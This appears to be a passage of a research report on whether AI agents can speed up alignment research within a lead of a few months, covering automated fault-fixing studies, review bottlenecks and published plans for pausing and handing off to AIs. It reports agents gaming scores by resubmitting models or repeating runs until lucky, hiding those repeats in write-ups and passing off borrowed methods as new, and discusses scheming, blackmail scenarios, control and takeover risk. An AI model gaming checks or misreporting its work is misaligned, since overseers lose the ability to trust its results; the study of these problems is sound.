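Wen's 800 agent-hours would take one agent 33 days if it worked around the clock. Whether using nine agents saved four weeks depends on how much they duplicated one another's work. One agent exploring nine directions in turn might have needed the full 33 days, or it might have learned enough from the first few to finish in ten. Neither study varied the number of agents systematically, as Trammell's proposed test of a ceiling on useful researchers would, so neither shows which is more likely.

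Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. The length of a training run limits this. If a thousand agents shared the 800 hours, each would get 48 minutes, but a training run could take almost two hours. At that length, no agent could finish a first experiment in time to use the results to choose a second.

In Chen and colleagues' longest runs, twelve agents spent seven days, about 2,000 agent-hours, trying to reduce ten faults at once in each of two larger models. Each agent had eight powerful chips. The score is again roughly the share of the gap closed.

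| Time since the start | Model with 32 billion weights | Model with 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| 3 days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 days | 21.6% | 38.7% |

On the smaller model, the agents made more than half of their progress in the first two hours. On the larger one, they found their best method by the third day and submitted 112 more methods in the remaining 80 hours without improving on it. Progress also came early in the shorter runs, where agents reached about four fifths of their final score in the first quarter of the time.

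The agents found methods with higher scores, but nearly all of them made the model refuse harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected them. On the smaller model, one such method scored 48 per cent, more than twice the best acceptable score. More agents would probably have found more methods of this kind, and might also have found an acceptable one. But after three days without progress, a developer would have good reason to give the agents a different problem.

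Progress that levels off so quickly is good news for a short sprint. If agents can get most of the available improvement on a scorable problem in one to three days, they could work through dozens of problems one after another in six months, or several teams could work on them all at once. Extra agents would then be more useful on new problems than on ones where earlier agents had stalled.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

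In September 2026, OpenAI ran a far larger team of agents on a mathematics problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on an unreleased model proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

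If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents on this problem wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole effort.

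OpenAI organised the agents much as Wen and colleagues did, but on a larger scale. It gave separate groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. Agents could communicate only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to other groups, including the one that succeeded. Keeping the groups apart at first would have let them develop different approaches before seeing one another's.

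The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. They apparently spent nearly all their effort on their own reasoning rather than on communicating. A human team of that size would spend far more of its time in meetings.

#### The step that came first

Even this effort had an important sequential step. OpenAI had given other agents an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. Because of this result, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from.

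If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, its work took more than half of the 88 hours and used about one per cent of the agents. Adding another 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes on the first day might not have sped up the result much, because they wouldn't have had the Euler solution yet. OpenAI also switched to a better version of its model partway through. Because the model, the number of agents and their instructions all changed, nobody can tell how long 1,000 agents would have taken.

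Other people had also done some of the thinking. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working for about a year on an approach to making the equations break down. Their progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved a version of the Euler result. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumour saves time, because people learn from it that a problem is worth attempting. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but can't rule out that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models.

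#### A check that doesn't wear out

Mathematics is ideal for thousands of agents because a computer can check a proof completely, so it didn't matter how many of the 10,000 agents went wrong as long as one was right. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. The translation and check took 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

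An alignment score becomes less trustworthy with more attempts. Suppose that random error typically moves a score up or down by three points, and that none of the methods works. The best of 160 methods will still seem to improve the score by about eight points, and the best of 10,000 by almost twelve. A developer can reduce this error by testing the leading methods again on new examples, but can't eliminate it as a proof checker does.

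Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4 per cent of the total. In 26 of these, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a winner. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Does a better score make a better model?

Researchers at Anthropic aren't convinced that fixes usually carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, agents could raise many benchmark scores during a sprint and still leave the model unsafe in situations the benchmarks don't cover.

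Other work supports this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, before the final stages of training, would change its behaviour. The documents had some effect in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to vanish after the model learned to reason. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the model behaved about equally well whichever documents it was trained on. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research papers, describes an attempt to stop models from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios reduced blackmail in the test but not misbehaviour in separate audits, so the test became less useful as a warning.

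Chen and colleagues saw this problem when they let agents work on a single benchmark. The best method for resisting hidden instructions closed 71 per cent of the gap on its own benchmark and 2 per cent on another, and it lowered the score on a third. When the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, their methods carried over. For every fault, the top method improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and most methods also helped in Petri's simulated conversations.

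The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues chose each unseen benchmark to measure the same fault with the same underlying cause. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate faults because a fix for one may not work on the other. Their agents therefore had to fix one kind of behaviour across new settings. Lindsey's remark is about changing a model's character, which would have to affect many kinds of behaviour.

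Much of the agents' extra searching may also have been wasted. For two faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri, where lower scores are safer, to test methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The best methods beat the mid-ranked ones by a wide margin on the benchmarks but by little or nothing in Petri's open-ended situations. Eight methods are too few to be sure that this pattern is general. If it is, a developer could stop each search early and would gain little by adding agents to push the benchmark score higher.

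#### The trial on a frontier model

The 60-hour search for data to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest either study came to what agents would do in a sprint. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on ten faults at once, and its best set of examples closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. That is impressive for 60 hours, given that the released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

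The comparison probably overstates Sonnet's performance. Sonnet chose its data using the same Petri audit that supplied the final score, while Anthropic had to prepare Opus 4.8 for everything its users might do. The checkpoint had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Further training might erase the gains, as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

#### Building the tests

All of these searches began after somebody had built the tests. For every benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. They rejected benchmarks that had wrong labels or where the model had misunderstood the question rather than misbehaved. Arcadia Impact, a research group that has tried automated alignment research, found that its scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard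 to study*.

For a new fault, building the test could easily take longer than searching for a fix. If people need three weeks to build the test, as in the 26-week example, and agents need three days to find a fix, adding agents could save at most three of the 24 days. Ten teams of people could build tests for ten different faults in the same three weeks, and the agents could then search for all ten fixes at once.

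## AI agents on open-ended research and the time humans need to check it

That approach works for faults that a test can detect. Much alignment research produces results that no program can check, such as an explanation of why a model misbehaved or an argument that a kind of training will still work in new situations. Someone who knows the subject has to read these results and decide whether they are right.

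Suppose an agent reports that a model attacks outsiders because of a habit it acquired in one part of its training. An expert has to work out what the experiment measured, whether another cause would have produced the same data, and whether the finding matters for other models. Colleagues can check the code and statistics in the meantime, but one person still has to understand the whole argument before judging the result, and the next experiment may depend on that judgment. More experts can check more results at once, but the time needed to check each result doesn't fall in proportion to their number.

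Brief reviews by people who don't know the question well are unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Reinventing a training method

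In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the write-up. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

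On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training down, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. But Fable 5 may be a poor guide to what its developer, Anthropic, could use in a sprint. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and the company could presumably lift that limit for its own staff.

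People still had to check everything, even though this task had a score. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, though the methods did little and drew on existing work. Owen and Bye conclude that having to check the agents' work undercuts the value of using AI for research.

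Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read. These results count against a simple division of labour in which experts supply the ideas and agents carry them out.

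### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues chose research questions that have no score. They took one from each of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question, from researchers at AISI, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate allowance for chips.

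The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

Both agents went wrong early and didn't recover. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then spent most of the remaining 110 or so hours on a paper arguing that nothing would work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks wouldn't have helped. If a developer ran a hundred such agents at once and each abandoned good ideas after a weak experiment,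 the developer would mostly get a hundred unconvincing negative results to read.

The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Sol found better data, but spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

Two questions are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues explain that they didn't study more because each review takes days of work by an expert who knows the question well. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, their collaborators weren't uniformly pessimistic about the research. Before seeing any results, twelve of them gave a median 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, as nine of the eleven who answered expected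 the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### Newer models

Both studies mainly used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Tests from October and November 2026 show progress, but experts still cannot leave the agents unsupervised. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* covers 25 machine learning problems on which agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

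METR's latest evaluations are the most relevant to alignment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet that standard without being one METR would use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill they would need to review conceptual alignment research.

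These results don't necessarily contradict METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An agent can speed up research a great deal without being able to run a project, if people choose the direction and a benchmark quickly shows what worked. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI research by AI probably responsible for most of the increase and no bottleneck in sight. Outsiders can't examine METR's case closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

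METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that shows how much people can gain in those conditions. Participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Timing the script showed whether it was faster, so nobody had to spend half a day deciding whether to believe the result.

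### Research that looks right and isn't

The authors who graded the agents' papers could easily tell that they were bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, is about research that passes review but is wrong. Its argument doesn't require agents to sabotage anything.

A developer wants to know how likely its next model is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Because it would be unsafe to deploy the model and wait for it to do harm, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what they can infer from it about the new model. This judgement has no clear criteria, and people can make systematic errors in it. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task".

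People make these mistakes too, but agents' mistakes may be harder to find. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

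Individually correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies look for scheming, and each would miss it half the time. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. Now suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, none of the studies would detect scheming. The chance that all ten miss it is then about one in ten, a hundred times higher. Adding more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce that chance.

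In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't get the chance to correct their errors this way, because the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous model that the developer has already released.

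So far this is only an argument about what could happen, with no measurement of how often it does. In the two studies of agents' research, people did find the errors. But the authors working with Kirgis had already spent months on the same questions, and Epoch AI had a published method to compare the agents' results with. Reviewers in a sprint would often be checking work on questions that nobody has answered.

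Splitting a difficult judgement into easier parts for different people might speed it up. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI, including debate, work this way. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions are enough. Some parts would still need expert judgement, such as deciding how relevant one experiment is to the new model. Somebody also has to recombine the answers, and nobody has a satisfactory way to do this when the uncertainties overlap, as in the ten studies that share a theory.

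### Checking 150 results

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the many ideas that AI will soon generate. A developer in an alignment research sprint would need to answer the same question within months.

Suppose agents produce 150 unscored candidate results in two days. Five agents tested about that many in one of Anthropic's runs, but those results had scores. At half a day each, one expert would need 75 working days, or 15 weeks, to check them all. Half a day is optimistic, because the reviewers in the Kirgis study needed days. At two days each, the total would be 300 working days.

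The table compares ways to review the batch. The figures are based on 130 working days in a 26-week sprint, assuming that agents wait for each batch to be reviewed before starting the next.

| Who checks what | Expert-days per batch | Days of checking | Full rounds in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert reads everything | 75 | 75 | 1 |
| Ten experts read everything | 75 | 7.5 | 13 |
| Ten experts read a random 30 | 15 | 1.5 | 37 |
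| AI reviewers pass on 34, which ten experts read | 17 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Ten experts spend an hour on each, with AI notes | 19 | 1.9 | 33 |

Ten experts greatly shorten the checking, to seven and a half days, because the 150 checks are separate and can be done in parallel. But the experts do nothing else for three quarters of the sprint, and people who can do this work are scarce. They may also apply different standards, as the conference committees did. The developer could keep the agents running during the checking and get more than 500 further results, but any that built on a false result from the first batch would be wasted. Keeping up with agents that never paused would take 38 experts.

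From a random sample, the developer can estimate roughly how many results are flawed, but not which ones. If 15 of the 150 are flawed, a sample of 30 will contain about three of them, leaving about twelve unread. If only five are flawed, the sample will miss all five about a third of the time. Missing flawed results may be acceptable when the results are ideas for further experiments, since a bad idea will probably fail later. It is much more dangerous when a single flawed result could lead the developer to conclude that its model is safe.

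Reading only the most impressive results favours runs that agents repeated until they got lucky. An agent could choose the sample instead, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to trust the agent's judgement about what matters.

AI reviewers could reject the worst work before an expert sees it. Suppose six of the 150 results are useful, and an AI reviewer passes 80 per cent of the useful ones and 20 per cent of the rest. The experts then receive about 34 results, five of them useful. The developer loses one useful result and saves 58 expert-days, which looks well worthwhile if the reviewer is that accurate.

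The evidence on whether AI can do this checking is mixed. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the coordinating agent caught all five cases in which an agent misreported a result. AI reviewers also found many of the flaws the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds. But that reviewer usually called the papers weak rejects when the experts thought they were far worse, and it listed the fatal flaws alongside trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything.

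With AI notes, experts would still look at every result, but an hour may be too short to find a problem the notes don't mention. If the reviewer and the author are copies of the same model, they likely both missed that problem. A developer might do better to have agents repeat their own experiments and discard results that don't replicate before anyone reads about them. Bowkis and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, in which one agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies and another tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The second agent's accuracy provides a score. Experts would have much less to read, though an accurate summary of mistaken research would also score well.

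### Designing the test becomes the slow step

Researchers can avoid most of this reading if they can turn a vague problem into one whose results can be scored. The weak-to-strong experiment did this for the question of how people could train AIs more capable than themselves.

A good test would reduce the expert time needed to check each batch of 150 results. Suppose experts first examine 30 results in depth, which takes 15 expert-days, to see whether the test's scores match their judgments. If they do, the experts could check only the five highest-scoring results in each later batch, which would take two and a half expert-days. Ten later batches would then take 40 expert-days, including the initial 15, compared with 750 if the experts read everything.

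But the test has to be designed first, and the steps must happen in sequence. Somebody has to define the vague problem, choose a measurable proxy for it, and build the test. Agents then have to work on it, because their ways of gaming it may appear only when they try to raise the score, as happened in the weak-to-strong experiment. The designers fix the loopholes and let the agents try again. If the test needs two of these cycles and each takes three weeks, six weeks of the sprint pass before anyone can rely on a score.

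More designers could try rival tests for the same problem. Agents can write the code, but they are less help in deciding what to measure, judging by METR's experience with evaluations that models designed. Mistakes in test design are also unusually harmful, because a flawed test misdirects every agent that tries to improve its score, whereas a flawed result wastes the work that builds on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse once agents also design the tests, because reviewers may find the flaws harder to spot.

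An AI reviewer could test the quality of agents' research. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality would let developers train agents to do better research, perhaps quickly. To find out whether a reviewer is reliable, a developer needs research of known quality. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed projects that are too recent for the model to have seen, or hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many the reviewers find. A developer can do both with an older model before a sprint begins, but would have to repeat part of the exercise with its newest agents, since better researchers may make mistakes that are harder to find.

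## What published plans assume about a lead of a few months

Several AI safety researchers have published plans for what a leading developer should do before and during a sprint. The plans are expert judgement, since nobody has carried one out. The planners also talk to one another a great deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Ryan Greenblatt wrote or co-wrote several of the plans, commented on Marius Hobbhahn's, and worked with Eli Lifland on the comparison of the slow and fast companies. Lifland also gave feedback on Forethought's interviews with AI researchers. The plans are more useful for working out the order in which steps must happen than for predicting how many months each will take.

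### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible situations by how much governments and companies are willing to do to prevent an AI takeover.

| Plan | Who acts | Time this gives safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
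| D | A small team in a company with little interest | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Plan C is an alignment sprint that Greenblatt expects to end in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which the company lets AIs take over making later AIs safe. The estimated risk of an AI takeover runs from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, given how likely and how dangerous each situation is.

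The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, calls its *AI 2040* (2026) a recommendation, not a prediction. The detailed scenario depicts Plan A, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, wrote an alignment roadmap to go with it. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors explains that the roadmap is written for Plan C, which has far less lead time than the scenario allows.

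### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and that its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover.

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI makes AI research staff more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer of early 2025. Some developers may be past this point. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but progress also depends on chips, so research labour may have sped up by more than that.

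In the second phase, the company keeps making its models more capable. It uses them for safety research but treats them as possible schemers and relies on "control", which means safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

The third phase, the pause, starts by default when models have enough general ability to take over both AI research and safety research, even if nobody can yet trust them to do so. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level of ability "Min-H", for minimum handoff. People then spend most of the lead making the models trustworthy and improving them at work that is hard to check, such as conceptual research.

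The fourth phase begins with the handoff, when AIs start developing their own successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. They have to keep each new generation aligned while either staying ahead of less careful competitors or holding them back, for instance through regulation.

#### The month at the end

The company can't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AIs need some of it after the handoff. Keeping a new generation of AIs aligned takes work on top of making it more capable, and a reckless competitor will skip that work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that AIs with a good start and about a month of lead would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, but puts a question mark after the figure.

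Greenblatt thinks AIs as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, which would give them more than two and a half years of thinking in a month. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, says that trusted AIs could speed themselves up for research that needs "substantial serial time", and that nobody would have to check their intermediate steps. Their training runs would still take as long as anyone else's.

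Subtracting that month from Plan C's two to nine months leaves one to eight months for people. Greenblatt also expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make the handoff safe. On these figures, a two-month lead is too short, and a one-month lead, the bottom of the roadmap's range, leaves no pause. The AIs might be able to gain more time after the handoff, for example by persuading governments to slow competitors. But the company will have to guess how to divide the lead, because it probably won't know how much time the AIs need.

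#### How much confidence the planners have in it

Published plans assume very little about a lead of a few months. Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. They recommend it as a way to use limited resources, for a company that believes others would run even greater risks if it stopped. They also call the roadmap a very rough draft.

They expect real companies to do worse. A company will probably scale past the point where it should have paused and never decide on a handoff. The AIs will end up in charge anyway as people become too slow to follow what is happening.

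The plan can also fail through lack of time alone. Its main method is to build tests, try improvements against them and repeat. Greenblatt and Larsen list these rounds being too slow as one possible failure, in which case they would switch to methods that researchers can trust on theoretical grounds without repeated testing. Few such methods exist, and inventing one is the kind of work that is hardest to speed up.

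### When to pause

A company can use its lead only once, so it has to choose when. Waiting gives it stronger AI labour for the sprint and a model closer to the ones it is worried about, but it also means running increasingly capable models that nobody has shown to be safe.

Greenblatt and Larsen would wait until Min-H but normally no longer. They think that after that point, human understanding would limit the research. Smarter AIs might produce more, but the company would have to hold them back until people had checked the work, as it already must with today's agents on open-ended questions. Greenblatt also argues that if people need a few months to make a handoff safe, it hardly matters whether the AIs that then take over work 20 times or 500 times as fast as people. A job of 20 person-months would take the slower AIs a month and the faster ones about a day, so waiting for the faster ones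 saves at most a month.

How much stronger the labour gets is very uncertain. Larsen's 80 per cent range for how much AI speeds up AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times. Safety research should speed up less, because more of it is confused and hard to check. One estimate in the roadmap calculates the safety research speed-up by raising the AI research speed-up to the power 0.6, so 3 times becomes about 2, and 15 times becomes about 5.

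The case for waiting also depends on what happens to the lead. Suppose the lead is six months now, and the company reserves one month of it for after the handoff. The table applies the two speed-ups to the 26-week example, in which AI labour can shorten every part of a round except the two weeks of training.

| Pause | Lead at that point | Speed-up of safety labour | Time for the sprint | Labour, in months at the present pace | Full rounds |
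|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 months | 2 times | 5 months | 10 | 4 |
| Late, lead unchanged | 6 months | 5 times | 5 months | 25 | 6 |
| Late, lead halved | 3 months | 5 times | 2 months | 10 | 2 |

If the lead holds, waiting is clearly better. But competitors will also use AI in their research, and if that doubles their pace, the lead halves. The late sprint then has no more labour than the early one and only half as many rounds. So a company that considers only labour when choosing when to pause will tend to pause too late, at least if its problem consists of steps that depend on one another. However, the company may learn more from two rounds on the right model than from four on a weaker one that lacks the fault.

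Greenblatt and Larsen describe several cases for stopping earlier. The most obvious is when the safeguards stop working before Min-H, though in Plan C they would accept some of this risk to have more time at the end. Another is when the lead is unusually large, which allows a pause both before Min-H and at it. The third is when security is poor. If competitors advance mostly by stealing the leader's models and methods, they slow down whenever the leader does, so slowing down early gives up almost none of the lead. Going beyond Min-H makes sense mainly if the company can still control smarter models and get more checked research out of them.

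Greenblatt has another reason for stopping near the minimum. In the Redwood Research post, he worries that companies will be inclined to keep scaling and use safety as an excuse, since they can always present a smarter model as a better research assistant. The worry seems fair, because that claim would sometimes be true.

#### Getting more time instead of using less

Some of the AI labour in the roadmap goes into lengthening the lead. AIs could help design ways to verify an international agreement, or build demonstrations that make governments take the risks more seriously. A company that gained three months this way would have more time for serial steps, including those that no amount of research labour can shorten. Success would depend on other people's decisions, and many of the technical options may need AIs well beyond the level that ends the first phase.

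The company could also let itself be overtaken, continue its safety research, and offer the results to whoever was ahead. The research would then have no fixed end date, and the decision would show governments and competitors that the company meant its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would agree to this, and a competitor in a hurry might not use the results.

### What five researchers expected in 2024

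The estimates of AI labour in these plans are mostly the planners' own. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case, in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as the employee. This gives the company 900 times the labour, while its supply of chips for experiments grows as usual. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

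| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Years of ordinary progress, and how long they would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 in 2 years; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 in 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 60 in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 in 1 year; 10 in 1 to 2 |

Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Even the most optimistic overall estimate, a factor of 20, is below the factor of 30 that faster thinking alone would give if nobody had to wait for results. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because small experiments mostly consist of writing code. One pointed out that some techniques work only at scale. For instance, training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it worked on their successors.

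The researchers disagreed about almost everything else. One said that eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 5 per cent, while two others said it would speed them up by two to five times. Researcher 4 expected the greatest speed-up at the beginning, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow over time. A six-month sprint would cover only the beginning. One researcher also worried that extra workers might add to each other's work because they would have to review each other's code.

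Over six months, the overall estimates imply between nine months' and ten years' worth of progress. They come from only five people, whom Forethought found through its interviewers' professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. The estimates also concern capabilities research, where a benchmark usually shows whether an idea worked.

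The lowest estimates now look too cautious. Researcher 1 expected complete automation to make progress only one and a half times as fast over the first three years. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was already higher, with people still choosing the research directions, although the bottom of its range was lower. The researchers' main point holds up better, since faster agents still have to wait for training runs.

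### Moving serial steps out of the sprint

Preparation lets the developer take a serial step before the sprint starts, so the step uses none of the lead, though it takes just as long.

If the first two tests in the 26-week example are ready on the first day, the first two rounds take five weeks each instead of eight. Two more eight-week rounds bring the total to exactly 26 weeks, so the team gets a fourth round without extra people or chips. A team of newcomers who need four weeks to learn would complete only two rounds, so training them beforehand and preparing two tests would double the number of rounds they complete. Preparing the second test in advance is a risk, because the team has to choose it before seeing the first result.

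Greenblatt and Larsen expect building tests and test environments to be a substantial part of the difficulty of their plan, possibly most of it. Much of this work can start with existing models, so preparation looks very worthwhile. Their second phase is also partly preparation. They expect AI to make safety research about three times as fast on average between the end of the first phase and the arrival of AIs that outperform the best human programmers. If that period lasted a year, a given safety staff would do as much work as it would in three years at today's pace, which is more than it would do in the best sprint in the table above.

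A developer can also save time by agreeing on priorities in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends defining the level of risk at which development must stop and giving both technical staff and leaders a way to call an emergency pause. Without such rules, a company might spend the first weeks of its lead arguing about whether the sprint has begun. It could also settle beforehand who decides between rival research directions and which teams get chips first.

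#### What was missing in early 2025

In 2024, Bowman's essay placed the field in a chapter called "Preparation". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked how that preparation was going in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He couldn't find a detailed public plan for such a company, and offered his own list as a bare minimum.

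He wanted each developer to have a full team building monitors, which are programs that watch a model's reasoning and actions for signs of scheming. Simple monitors cost almost nothing to run, but he thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work, and each would need its own data and a lot of tuning. He also wanted about a hundred times as much research on control, applied to the companies' best models, and hundreds of tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. He considered strong security for model weights essential, since alignment work on a stolen model may never be used. Most of these jobs take months of trial and error, and almost all can start before the model that the sprint will study is available.

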